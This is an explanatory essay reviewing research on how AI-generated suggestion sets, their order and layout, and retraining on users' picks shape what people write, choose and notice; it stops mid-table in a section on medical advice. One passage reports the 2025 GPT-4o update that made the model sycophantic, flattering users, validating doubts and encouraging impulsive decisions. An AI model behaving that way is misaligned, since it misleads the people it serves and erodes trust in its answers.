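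The displayed replies were shorter and more positive than those in the inventory. The clicked replies were shorter and more positive still, though by a smaller margin. Users did prefer brief, cheerful replies, but the software's ranking had already had a larger effect in the same direction before they saw any options. A company that took the clicks as a record of what people like to write would partly be measuring its own ranking. The researchers couldn't read the emails for privacy reasons, so some of the shift may have suited the messages that came in.

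Robertson and colleagues also asked 259 people to judge replies to invented emails. Most of the replies were based on suggestions then in use at a large email provider. In one example, the email reports a clean bill of health from the doctor and the reply is "That's too bad." Judges rated such emotional mismatches as even less appropriate than rude replies. The team had picked the pairs because they were problematic, so the ratings don't measure how often bad suggestions occur. When the judges repaired the replies, they were seven times as likely to add words as to remove them, and they added the most to the rude replies, about seven words on average. One employee the team interviewed said people don't usually say no without an explanation, because it "could look like a cold harsh reply".

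This is a problem for the forced "no" in Smart Reply. The set contains both answers, but a yes takes one tap, whereas a polite no takes a tap and a sentence of explanation. Robertson and colleagues worry about a request to work over the weekend that comes with the suggestion "Yes, absolutely". None of these studies measured whether users agreed to more than they otherwise would have. If they did, the cause would be the effort of declining politely, which adding a third or fourth curt refusal wouldn't reduce.

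### What the set does to a conversation

To test whether the options change the result, researchers have to vary only the options. Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) did this in *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, with 291 pairs of people who discussed a policy issue by text message. Some pairs could pick from Google's suggested replies, some from replies that raters had judged positive, some from replies judged negative, and some had no suggestions. All participants could type their own messages.

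Conversations with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative than those with positive suggestions or with Google's. When the researchers removed the suggested messages from the transcripts, the difference almost disappeared. This means the suggestions affected the tone mainly through the replies people picked, and seeing negative options had little effect by itself. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than having no suggestions, so the experiment is better evidence that a skewed set can change a conversation's tone than that Google's set did.

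In another experiment with 219 pairs, the same team randomly assigned who had Google's suggested replies available. These replies made up 14.3% of messages on average. People whose partner used more of them rated the partner as more cooperative and felt closer to them. But people who suspected their partner of using suggestions rated the partner as less cooperative, and their suspicions were only weakly related to actual use (a correlation of 0.22). A user who picks a friendly suggestion may therefore seem friendlier than if they had typed their own reply, as long as the other person doesn't suspect it was suggested. Hohenstein and Jung reported in 2020 that suggested replies raised trust between partners, and in a related experiment people blamed the AI for conversations that went badly.

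The developer's instructions to the model can matter as much as the tone. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2026) had 711 people discuss a divisive political topic in small chat rooms, which they could leave for other rooms between rounds. Some received suggested messages based on their own opinion, and they stayed about as sorted by opinion as before. Others received suggestions that also took the rest of the group's views into account. Their rooms became more mixed and the tone more positive, although many participants used few suggestions or none. Telling people to consider the group's views when writing, without giving them suggestions, had no detectable effect on the sorting.

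The participants in that study made the final decision on every message. They didn't know that a line in the model's instructions would affect whom they talked to, though in this case most of them would probably have approved of this.

### When the suggestions change the writer

The agenda-setter model predicts that a tilted set of options loses its influence once people can easily refuse it, but the best-known experiment on opinionated writing tools challenges that prediction.

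In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote without an assistant. The rest had an assistant based on GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Whenever a participant paused, the assistant suggested a continuation in grey text. Participants could accept it word by word, ask for another or keep typing. They were approving one suggestion at a time rather than choosing from a set, and refusing took no effort.

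Participants whose assistant favoured social media were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to argue that social media is good. The critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Convenience explains part of the effect. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, but it still shifted the posts of those who took four to six minutes by 0.20. Participants also did most of the writing themselves, typing 63% of their sentences without help and accepting only 11.5% whole from the assistant.

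Participants' opinions also shifted. In a survey after the task, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few participants noticed the slant. Of those who probably agreed with their assistant's suggestions, 10% found them unbalanced, as did 30% of those who probably disagreed.

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, voters know what they want and no proposal changes it, but the writers Jakesch and colleagues studied partly worked out what they thought while writing, with the suggestions in front of them. In the warranty example, suppose refusing is easy enough that the clerk accepts only letters within 1 point of her ideal, but months of reading sales talk have moved that ideal from 0 to 2. She will now accept a letter at 3, which she would have refused before she started using the tool, because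 being able to refuse easily protects only her current preferences.

The researchers deliberately gave the assistant a strong slant, and raters judged that 86% of the full sentences it suggested took the intended side. An ordinary assistant would be less one-sided on most topics. The researchers also surveyed people minutes after the task, so we don't know whether the change of opinion lasted.

### Whether warnings help

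If people don't notice the slant, one remedy is to tell them about it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two experiments with 2,582 participants, who wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Opinions again moved towards the assistant's side. They moved further than when people just read the same suggestions as ordinary text, so writing with the suggestions has an effect beyond that of the arguments they contain.

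Warnings made no difference, whether they came before or after the writing. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American.

Two other recent studies are more encouraging about warnings in general. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), participants sorted tissue samples as healthy or diseased, first with advice from an AI that made systematic errors and then alone. A warning that the AI could be wrong reduced how much of its bias they took on. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT argued against an economic misconception that people held, over three rounds of conversation, and it was less persuasive when they perceived it as politically biased.

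These results can all be true. Someone who doubts the AI's advice about a tissue sample can look at the cells again, since the task comes with a rule for telling the two kinds apart. In a conversation, a listener knows the argument comes from the chatbot and can discount it. A suggestion in the middle of a writer's own sentence gives the writer no fact to check and no obvious adviser to distrust, and once accepted it looks like the writer's own view. If this explanation is right, a warning would help the clerk more with the 14-day deadline, which she can look up, than with the tone of her letters. That is a guess, because all three studies gave people one suggestion or one adviser rather than a set to pick from.

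### How picks shape the next set

Many companies also use people's picks to train later models, so those picks help determine the options that later models offer.

Suppose a model writes two types of letter, A and B, in equal numbers. It shows them in random pairs. When a pair contains one of each, people pick A two times out of three. The company then retrains the model so that it writes A and B in the proportions in which people picked them. If A's share is *p*, both letters are type A with probability *p*², and the pair is mixed with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). The new share is

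*p*² + ⅔ · 2*p*(1 − *p*).

The share of type A letters rises from 50% to 58.3% after one round and 66.4% after two. After seven rounds it reaches 93% and people rarely see a B, even though a third of those who had a real choice in each round preferred B.

The same thing can happen with a flaw. In the earlier calculation, a flaw that doubled a letter's chance of being picked from a set of four raised the share of flawed letters sent from 10% to 15.2%. If the shop's supplier retrains on those picks alone, 15.2% of the letters in the next sets will have the flaw before anyone picks.

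| Rounds of retraining | Share of type A (pairs) | Share of flawed letters (sets of four) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 58.3% | 15.2% |
| 2 | 66.4% | 22.6% |
| 3 | 73.9% | 32.3% |

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved the general result. Give every possible output a score *s*, so that an output with twice the score is twice as likely to be picked from the same set. With K candidates per set, each round of retraining on the picks raises the average score by at least

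((K − 1)/K) × (variance of *s*) / (highest possible *s*).

The gain is large when the outputs differ a lot in appeal and shrinks as they become more alike. If the process is repeated enough times, only the outputs with the highest score remain. Larger sets speed this up. With sets of four instead of pairs, type A would reach 62.7% after the first round.

The proof assumes that everyone shares the same tastes and that the model learns the picks perfectly. It also does not show whether a high score is deserved. Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with small pictures of animals and vehicles, using an image classifier in place of human pickers. When the classifier favoured aeroplanes, the model produced almost nothing else within ten rounds. When it favoured the pictures it could classify most confidently, whatever their subject, some subjects still crowded out others because they were easier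 to classify.

Mixing in original data slows the drift or stops it. If half of the training letters always come from the original even mix, type A settles at about 58% instead of taking over. Ferbach and colleagues found the same pattern with pictures. When real photographs made up two thirds of the training data, the subjects stayed in balance and the average score still rose somewhat. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025), however, a limited amount of real data was not enough to undo the effect of deliberately distorted choices.

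Ferbach and colleagues point to an existing dataset of users' picks, JourneyDB. This public collection of Midjourney images includes only those that a user picked from a set and asked to have enlarged, so any model trained on it is trained on users' picks.

People's tastes may also change between rounds. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw the answer of an AI with a known bias. When the AI disagreed with them, they changed their answer about a third of the time. If users' tastes shift towards the model's output while the model adapts to their picks, those picks are a poor record of what they originally wanted.

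The clearest case from a real product involves ratings rather than picks. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and three days later began withdrawing the update because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy, and it noted that user feedback can favour more agreeable answers.

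A thumbs-up rates a single reply, and OpenAI had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much damage the ratings did by themselves. More user feedback would not have caught the problem, because users in small trials before the release had seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company relied on the users' response.

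## How order, number and layout affect the pick

A company can change what people pick without rewriting any of the options. It can put a different letter on top, show six letters instead of three, or place one letter between two more extreme ones. Most of the evidence comes from studies of people choosing among options, though in several studies the options were posters, jams or photographs rather than AI output.

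### One, three or six suggestions

Buschek, Zürn and Eiband (2021), in *The Impact of Multiple Parallel Phrase Suggestions on Email Input*, had 156 people write four short emails each, such as birthday wishes to a boss or a request for a new ID card. Each person wrote one email without suggestions and the other three with one, three and six suggestions at a time. The suggestions were phrases of up to four words from GPT-2, which the researchers had trained further on old business emails. They appeared whenever the writer paused for a quarter of a second.

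The study shows what changes when people go from approving one suggestion to choosing among several, although its suggestions were four-word phrases rather than full candidates such as complete letters.

| Suggestions per list | None | One | Three | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lists from which writers took a phrase | – | 10% | 15% | 19% |
| Accepted phrases that writers later changed | – | 26% | 20% | 18% |
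| Time to pick a phrase | – | 2.4 s | 4.0 s | 5.5 s |
| Suggested words in the finished email | – | 15 | 22 | 20 |
| Time to write the email | 196 s | 188 s | 209 s | 247 s |

Longer lists helped only a little. People took something from 15% of the lists of three phrases and 19% of the lists of six. If every phrase had an independent 10% chance of suiting the writer, those figures would have been 27% and 47%. The software listed the likeliest phrases first, so the later ones were probably weaker, and a few participants complained that the phrases differed in wording more than in meaning.

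The fall in editing is harder to interpret. Buschek and colleagues think that people with more phrases to choose from found one closer to what they wanted to say, so they had less to fix. But writers who have just compared six phrases and picked the best may also feel that they have finished checking. The times fit this explanation too. Each extra phrase added only about 0.6 seconds to the pick, while reading four words takes about a second at an ordinary 240 words a minute. But people may have stopped reading as soon as they found a phrase they liked.

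A rough calculation from the averages shows that the share of phrases edited fell because writers took more phrases and left nearly all the additional ones unchanged. For every 100 lists, they edited about three of the phrases they took, whether each list held one, three or six. The number they left unchanged rose from about 7 with one phrase per list to 12 with three and 16 with six. Testing whether the additional phrases were better or just less closely read would require planting errors in some of them, which this study didn't do.

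People writing in a foreign language took a phrase from 17% of lists, compared with 12% for native speakers, and longer lists raised their rate more. Buschek and colleagues leave open whether these writers got more help from the suggestions or had more trouble spotting problems.

### The top of the list

In lists of three, writers chose the first phrase 7.3% of the time, the second 5.6% and the third 4.0%. The first phrase therefore got about 43% of all picks, compared with 33% if picks were spread evenly. In lists of six, it got about 32%, compared with an even share of 17%.

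These figures can't show that people favour the top phrase because of its position. The model had also given that phrase the highest probability, and the writer could accept it by pressing Tab once, while the others took arrow keys or a mouse. Many real tools combine these advantages, so a company that moves a reply to the top can expect more people to send it, whichever advantage is responsible.

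Separating the effect of position from that of quality requires shuffling the options. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes data from quiz questions with randomly ordered answers. People chose the first answer 20.9% of the time, slightly less than the 25% expected by chance with four options.

Other experiments have found that position strongly affects what people choose. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes a classic one in which the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked people to judge four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one.

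People answering a quiz question can look for the right answer, but people choosing among four identical pairs of stockings have only position to go on. If that explains the difference, position matters most when the options are hard to tell apart, as a model's answers to one request often are.

At the furniture shop, the harm from not comparing letters depends on how the software orders them. If the order is random and the clerk takes the top letter without comparing on 40% of requests, she loses 40% of the gain from choosing. With four letters and ratings that correlate 0.5 with true quality, that gain falls from 0.51 standard deviations to 0.31. She still sends no more flawed letters than if she picked at random on those occasions. But if the software puts the most typical letters first, and most shops allow 14 days for returns, she will tend to send the letter with the wrong deadline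 whenever she doesn't compare.

Order can also sway a model that compares the options for the user. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini compared pairs of answers and mostly preferred the one it received first on 21 of 29 questions. GPT-4.1-mini did so on 17 of 29, which is within the range of chance. Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. But if a developer asks a model which of several programs to use, the recommendation could depend partly on the order in which she pasted them in.

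### The middle of the set

People may also favour an option because of what surrounds it. Chen and Jiao (2026), in *Central Tendency Bias in Human Selection of AI-Generated Design Variations*, tested this with posters on eight themes. They placed each theme's posters on a style scale from −3 (very sparse) to +3 (very busy). A varied set of eight posters covered the whole scale, with two at the midpoint. A set of similar posters stayed between −1 and +1.

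Fifty people looked at each set of posters in a randomly arranged grid and picked their favorite. The two posters in the middle of the style scale got 56% of the picks in the varied sets and 34% in the similar sets, compared with the 25% expected from random picking.

Chen and Jiao's preferred explanation is ensemble perception, the eye's ability to quickly average a group of objects. This average would then pull people's taste towards it. They acknowledge that the *compromise effect*, the tendency to prefer an option between two extremes, would produce the same result. That explanation needs no special account of vision. An even simpler possibility is that most people dislike very sparse and very crowded posters, which appeared only in the varied sets. One way to find out would be to show the same poster in the middle of one set and at the edge of another.

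The 34% figure for similar sets understates how often people picked a middle design, because Chen and Jiao counted only two of the four posters at the midpoint. If the other two were equally popular, 68% of the picks from similar sets went to the middle, where chance would give 50%. The varied sets, at 56%, still show the stronger pull toward the middle relative to chance.

Despite the paper's title, the researchers made the posters by hand, because image generators would not have given them enough control over style. They recruited 50 people aged 18 to 35 through university mailing lists. The study gives some reason to suspect that a more varied grid doesn't lead to equally varied picks, but it is too small and too artificial to establish this.

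If the compromise effect carries over to letters, it changes the earlier example of a firm that wanted the clerk to push warranties on customers. In that example, the firm had to leave out the letter she wanted. If the clerk avoids extremes, the firm could show her a letter with no sales talk alongside one that scores 4 and one that scores 8, and she might well send the one that scores 4.

When the options disagree about a fact, the middle one is not a safe choice. If three draft letters give the customer 14, 21 and 30 days to return the sofa, it is a mistake to pick the one that says 21 just because it falls between the other two.

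### Choice overload

A common worry about long lists is *choice overload*, the idea that people with too many options become less willing to choose or less happy with what they chose. The idea became famous largely through an experiment that Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published in 2000. They set up a tasting table in a grocery store with either 6 or 24 jams and gave visitors a discount coupon. Of the visitors who saw 6 jams, 30% bought one, compared with 3% of those who saw 24.

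Later experiments often failed to find the effect. *Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 comparisons from 50 experiments with 5,036 people in total. The average effect was practically zero, at 0.02 standard deviations.

That average covers results in both directions. In one experiment, people chose from 4 or 16 chocolates. Those with a clear idea of their ideal chocolate did 0.36 standard deviations better with 16, while those without one did 0.72 standard deviations worse.

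Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, examined such differences across 99 comparisons. Overload was more likely when the options were complex, the decision was difficult, people were unsure what they wanted, or they wanted to spend little effort. Once the researchers took these conditions into account, the overall effect was significant. The two analyses therefore conflict less than their main findings suggest, since gains for some people and losses for others can cancel out.

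Neither is much of an argument against showing four letters instead of two. In Scheibehenne and colleagues' data, even the "small" sets averaged seven options, and the large ones averaged 34. The comparisons closest to an AI tool had conflicting results. In an experiment with 69 people, those choosing from ten products were about half a standard deviation less satisfied than those choosing from three. In another, 280 people chose from either 3 or 12 red wines, and the number made almost no difference.

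These experiments measured outcomes such as satisfaction and whether people chose at all, but not whether people overlooked a defect in what they chose. A clerk could therefore be happy with a list too long for her to check. In the email study, 62% of writers called three suggestions "just right" and 44% said the same of six, although an email took 51 seconds longer to write with six suggestions than with none.

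### Whether people know what swayed them

People could correct for the influence of order and layout if they noticed it, but Nisbett and Wilson's participants did not. None of them mentioned position as a reason for preferring a pair of stockings, and they cited differences in quality that did not exist.

Chen and Jiao also asked participants for their reasons, and those who picked a middle poster gave much the same reasons as those who picked another. This is weak evidence because participants had to choose from "more attractive", "more creative", "more practical" or "unclear", so anyone who knowingly avoided the extremes could not say so.

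In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested people's knowledge of their own choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had *not* chosen, then asked the person to explain the choice.

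People noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps right away, and at most 26% when everything they reported afterwards is included. Many explained a choice they had never made, sometimes citing features that only the wrong face had. Johansson and colleagues called this *choice blindness*.

Wu repeated the experiment with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of chatbot responses. For four of the pairs, the next page showed the response they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants objected to 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

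One participant had picked an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which said that Lucifer was a planet. The participant praised this second answer for "specific and accurate information".

Such complete confusion was less common than the 9% suggests. Only 21% of the explanations drew on the swapped response, while 34.5% drew on the one the person had originally picked, and most of the others were too vague to assign to either. The page also showed only one response, so people could not compare the two again, and their answers had no consequences.

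How often people notice that their choice or rating has been changed varies widely between experiments. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, people detected 34% of swaps with neutral faces and 18% with sad ones. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants detected 40.5% of the changes researchers had made to the participants' earlier ratings. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports that people noticed 19% of swaps immediately and 61% at some point.

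Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to the original interpretation in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*. They suspected that many people notice a swap and keep quiet. They ran the test on a computer, using colour photographs with 41 people and faces with another 23. Afterwards they revealed the trick and asked participants to identify the affected pairs.

| Study | Material | Swaps reported at once | Swaps identified at any point |
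|---|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues | Faces | 13% | At most 26% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Colour photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues | Faces | 60% | 72% |
| Wu | AI answers | 9% | Not measured |

With the colour photographs, participants later identified 83% of the swaps they had not mentioned at the time, and they rarely named a pair that had not been swapped. Even when they said nothing, their pupils had widened at the swapped pictures, a sign of surprise. Ten people never objected during the experiment, and nine of them said they had assumed the wrong pictures were part of it. Others thought they had pressed the wrong key. With faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass, so some of the blindness may be real, or people may have forgotten the faces.

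Whether people fail to notice or fail to speak up matters a lot to psychologists, but either way the immediate result for the furniture shop is that the wrong letter goes out. The shop also can't rely on the clerk's stated reasons. If it asks her to write down why she picked a letter, she may give a sensible answer whether or not she compared the three, and even if the letter on her screen isn't the one she picked.

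A clearer view of a problem might help someone who hasn't noticed it, but someone who has noticed it needs a reason to think it is a mistake worth reporting. In three experiments, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025, *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*) found that people reported more swaps when the experimenter seemed less reliable. A clerk who assumes the shop's software gets the rules right may see "14 days", feel briefly puzzled, and send the letter anyway.

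## Whether people notice when every option is wrong

The most direct evidence on how often people notice that every option is wrong comes from experiments in which they chose from sets of AI-generated options, including one set with no correct option.

### What a comparison leaves out

Suppose the clerk scores the three letters at 70, 60 and 50 points but misses that they all give the wrong deadline, which should take 30 points off each. Their true scores are 40, 30 and 20. The order and the gaps are the same, so her comparison of the letters is still accurate. But if a letter needs 50 points to be fit to send, all three fail. To notice that, she has to compare them with something outside the set, such as the shop's 30-day rule.

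Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, separates two reasons why she might let a bad set through. *Sensitivity* is how well she tells bad sets from good ones. The *criterion* is how much evidence she needs before she rejects a set. Let *H* be the share of all-wrong sets that she rejects, and *F* the share of sets containing a good letter that she rejects by mistake. Then

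sensitivity *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on the bell curve. It turns 50% into 0, 84% into about 1 and 16% into about −1. A sensitivity of 0 means guessing, and a high criterion means reluctance to reject.

Suppose one clerk rejects 84% of the bad sets and 50% of the good ones, while another rejects 50% of the bad sets and 16% of the good ones. The first catches more bad sets, but both have a sensitivity of 1. The first is just more willing to reject a set (*c* = −0.5, against +0.5). If an experiment counts only the bad sets people reject, its results can't show whether people are better at distinguishing bad sets from good ones or just more willing to reject both.

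Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply this theory to people who watch for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) takes the same approach and lists reasons an overseer might miss a warning sign, including a poor interface, too little time, and a lack of attention, motivation or training.

### Two kinds of verdict on the same answers

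Chatbot Arena, a public website, let visitors write a request and read answers from two unnamed models. Visitors could then vote for one answer, call a tie, or reject both by pressing "both are bad". In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million of these votes, cast from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions stayed fixed.

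For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, from a base that averaged 17%. The share rose in all fourteen pairs that had plenty of votes in both years, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Yet in 2024, when people cast most of the votes, those who picked a winner chose the stronger model about as often at the end of the year as at the start.

Chen and colleagues describe a voter who rejects both answers when the better one falls below a threshold. The threshold may have risen as people got used to better AI, people may have started reading more closely and finding more faults, or both. Harder requests could also explain the rise in rejections, but it barely changed when the researchers controlled for the language, content and difficulty of the requests. The rise also appeared within the same voters over time, though voters could be identified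 only by internet address.

Nobody checked whether the rejected answers were bad, so the votes can't show how often people were right to reject them. A count of rejections is a poor measure of quality. By August 2024, people still called both answers bad in about one vote in five, even though a typical model on the site would have been expected to score about 78% against a typical one from May 2023. Arena voters also lose nothing by rejecting both answers, whereas a clerk who rejects three letters still has a customer waiting for a reply.

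### Four wrong date patterns

Researchers need to know which options are wrong to test whether people reject a bad set when they should. For this, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) used regular expressions in *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*. Regular expressions are patterns that define which strings of characters a program accepts. Websites use them to check that a date or a phone number has the right form.

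Fifty people with programming experience saw a description of a pattern and a list of four candidates. They could pick one, say none was correct, or say they were unsure. One task asked for a pattern that accepts only real calendar dates, written as month, day and four-digit year. An AI model had written several candidates for it, and none of the four on the list was right.

| Candidate | What is wrong with it | People who picked it |
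|---|---|---|
| First | Accepts only two-digit years, so it refuses every date in the required form | 6 |
| Second | Refuses the 31st of every month, and 29 February | 7 |
| Third | Has the same faults as the second, and also accepts 31 April, June, September and November | 19 |
| Fourth | Accepts any digits, such as 99/99/9999 | 0 |

Of the 50 people, 32 picked a pattern that would have failed in use, 13 correctly said that none of the patterns worked, and 5 were unsure.

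People weren't especially good at comparing the patterns either. Everyone avoided the fourth, whose fault is easy to see, but the most popular choice was the third, which makes every mistake the second does, plus four more. The third has separate rules for long and short months, which may have made it look the most careful, but it gets them the wrong way round. Prasad and colleagues think people found the patterns too tedious to work through and made their best guess.

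The task's main weakness as a test of absolute judgement is that the only set without a right answer also had the longest patterns. People may have missed that every option was wrong because they couldn't read the patterns, rather than because they never asked whether any was good enough. A letter with a wrong deadline is much easier to read than these patterns.

### Judging examples instead of patterns

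Prasad and colleagues built a tool, PICK, that has people judge examples rather than patterns. For the dates task, it would show a person a few dates, and the person would say whether the finished pattern should accept each one. Most people know that 31 January is a real date, even if they can't tell by reading a pattern whether it accepts that date.

The software looks for examples on which the remaining candidates disagree and shows them in pairs. If the user accepts an example, every candidate that matches it gets an upvote and every other candidate gets a downvote. If the user rejects an example, the candidates that match it get a downvote but the others get no vote, so a candidate can't win merely because the user disliked its rivals. Two downvotes eliminate a candidate, and in the experiments the winner also needed at least four upvotes.

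The table applies these rules to the four date patterns, with dates chosen for illustration. It shows each pattern's running total of downvotes.

| Date shown | User's answer | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 01/31/2024 | Accept | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 04/31/2024 | Reject | 1 | 1 | 2 (out) | 1 |
| 03/31/2024 | Accept | 2 (out) | 2 (out) | out | 1 |
| 99/99/9999 | Reject | out | out | out | 2 (out) |

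The first round, which covers the first two dates, eliminates the popular third pattern, and the second round eliminates the rest. The user needs to know only four facts about the calendar to find out that every option was wrong. She doesn't have to read any of the patterns or decide for herself that "none of these" is the right answer.

Two more groups of 50 people used the tool, one with the list of patterns visible and one without. They did the dates task and three others that each had one correct candidate. The three were "Words of a and b" (words made of those two letters with a *b* in every even position), "Times" (valid 24-hour times), and "Variable names" (names that begin with a letter or an underscore).

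| Task | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates (no correct candidate) | 26% | 70% | 66% |
| Words of a and b | 22% | 60% | 72% |
| Times | 62% | 66% | 84% |
| Variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |

Each percentage is the share of people who reached the right result, which for dates meant eliminating every candidate. The gains on dates and on words of a and b are far too large to be due to chance. On times, only the group without the list did significantly better than the list-only group, and on variable names neither group did. Hiding the list made no significant difference to people using the tool.

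In the list-only group, 13 people said they regularly used or wrote regular expressions, and none of them solved both hard tasks. In a group this small, that could easily happen even if regular users did as well as everyone else. The chance would be about 47%, assuming success on one task was unrelated to success on the other. The result does make it unlikely that they were good at these tasks. If each of them had a 50% chance of solving each task, there would be only about a 2% chance that none solved both.

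Six of the ten most experienced people who used the tool with the list visible said they would have confidently picked from the list on every task without seeing any examples.

### A sharper eye or a quicker no

Users of PICK can get the dates task right through carelessness. A user who sorts examples carelessly will contradict herself and downvote every candidate until none are left, which is the correct answer on that task. How easily this happens depends on how many downvotes the software requires to eliminate a candidate, so the designers in effect set part of the user's criterion. In trial runs, one downvote was enough, and large shares of participants rejected the whole set. Requiring two cut those shares by 27% on average.

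There is some evidence that the tool makes people reject too much. In a second study, on rules for who may access which files or systems, every set contained a correct candidate. Prasad and colleagues noticed that wrong answers in each tool group were two to four times as likely as those in the list-only group to be rejections of every candidate. They hadn't planned this comparison and didn't test it for significance. They don't report the same figure for the regular-expression tool groups.

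Still, rejecting too many candidates can't explain the whole gain, because people lose points for it whenever a correct candidate is present. On the task with words made of the letters a and b, people who used the tool got the right answer about three times as often as people who saw the list.

Results from the same task set rough limits on the two signal detection measures. With the list alone, 7 of the 50 people (14%) wrongly said that no candidate for words of a and b was correct. For the tool groups, the least favorable assumption is that everyone who got this task wrong rejected the whole set.

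| Group | Rejected all when none was right (dates) | Rejected all when one was right (words of a and b) | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| List only | 26% | 14% | 0.4 |
| Examples and list | 70% | At most 40% | At least 0.8 |
| Examples only | 66% | At most 28% | At least 1.0 |

Even on that assumption, the tool groups come out better at telling a bad set from a good one. They were almost certainly readier to reject sets as well. Their readiness would match the list group's only if fewer than 2% of them had wrongly rejected the set for words of a and b. The jump from 26% to about 70% therefore probably reflects both better judgment and greater readiness to reject, but nobody can say in what proportion. With 50 people in each group and two tasks that differ in difficulty, the worst-case differences in sensitivity could be due to chance. The better scores on words of a and b are firmer evidence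 that people were judging better.

The list-only group's sensitivity of 0.4 is poor, and its criterion of about 0.9 means that people were also reluctant to reject all the options. They could choose an explicit "none is correct" option without penalty, but most still picked a pattern.

### When a good option is there

Like the first study, the access study had three groups of 50 and compared a plain list with the tool. The candidates were policies on matters such as who may view or grade a student's assignment. A correct policy came with three altered versions. One allowed too much, one allowed too little, and one did both.

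| Policy | List only | Examples and list | Examples only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting documents | 40% | 66% | 70% |
| Grading | 46% | 68% | 66% |
| Servers and firewalls | 46% | 60% | 64% |

Both tool groups did significantly better on the accounting policy, but only the group that could also see the list did significantly better on grading. The other differences were in the same direction but could be due to chance.

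The groups also tended to make different mistakes. Someone who wrongly eliminates every policy knows they have nothing to install, but someone who picks one that is almost right may not find out for months that trainees can edit the accounts. Similarly, a shop clerk who wrongly discards three good letters wastes a few minutes, while one who keeps a bad letter misinforms a customer.

A third study used linear temporal logic, a notation for rules about sequences of events, such as "whenever the red light is on, the blue light will be on then or later". Beginners using PICK reached the right formula 56% of the time. In two earlier studies, people trained in the notation were right 43% and 44% of the time, but they wrote their own formulas, while the beginners judged examples that led them to one of several ready-made formulas. The beginners did clearly better on only one of the three tasks.

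All the participants were paid crowdworkers who had no use for the result, and Prasad and colleagues can't rule out that some asked a language model for help. A developer whose own program depends on a pattern might read the list more carefully, or might be in more of a hurry.

### Medical suggestions

People judging dates knew the answer once they saw the right example. Most people don't recognize the right answer to a medical question this way, so a list of possible illnesses gives them little to judge it by.

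In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave each of 1,298 people in Britain one or two of ten invented medical situations, such as a sudden, severe headache on a night out. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and list the conditions they had considered. Some consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all from 2024. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. Many people know the study as "Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions", the title in the University of Oxford's announcement.

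When the researchers gave the models the full description, their output included at least one relevant condition 95% of the time. People who used the same models named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 76% higher odds of naming one than the people who had AI help.

Much of this loss happened before users made any choice. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's opening message left out information the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of all conversations. The rest of the loss came afterwards. At most about a third of the final answers included a relevant condition, so at least half of the people who had seen one in their conversation left it out of their answer.

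| | Conditions per conversation | Share that were relevant |
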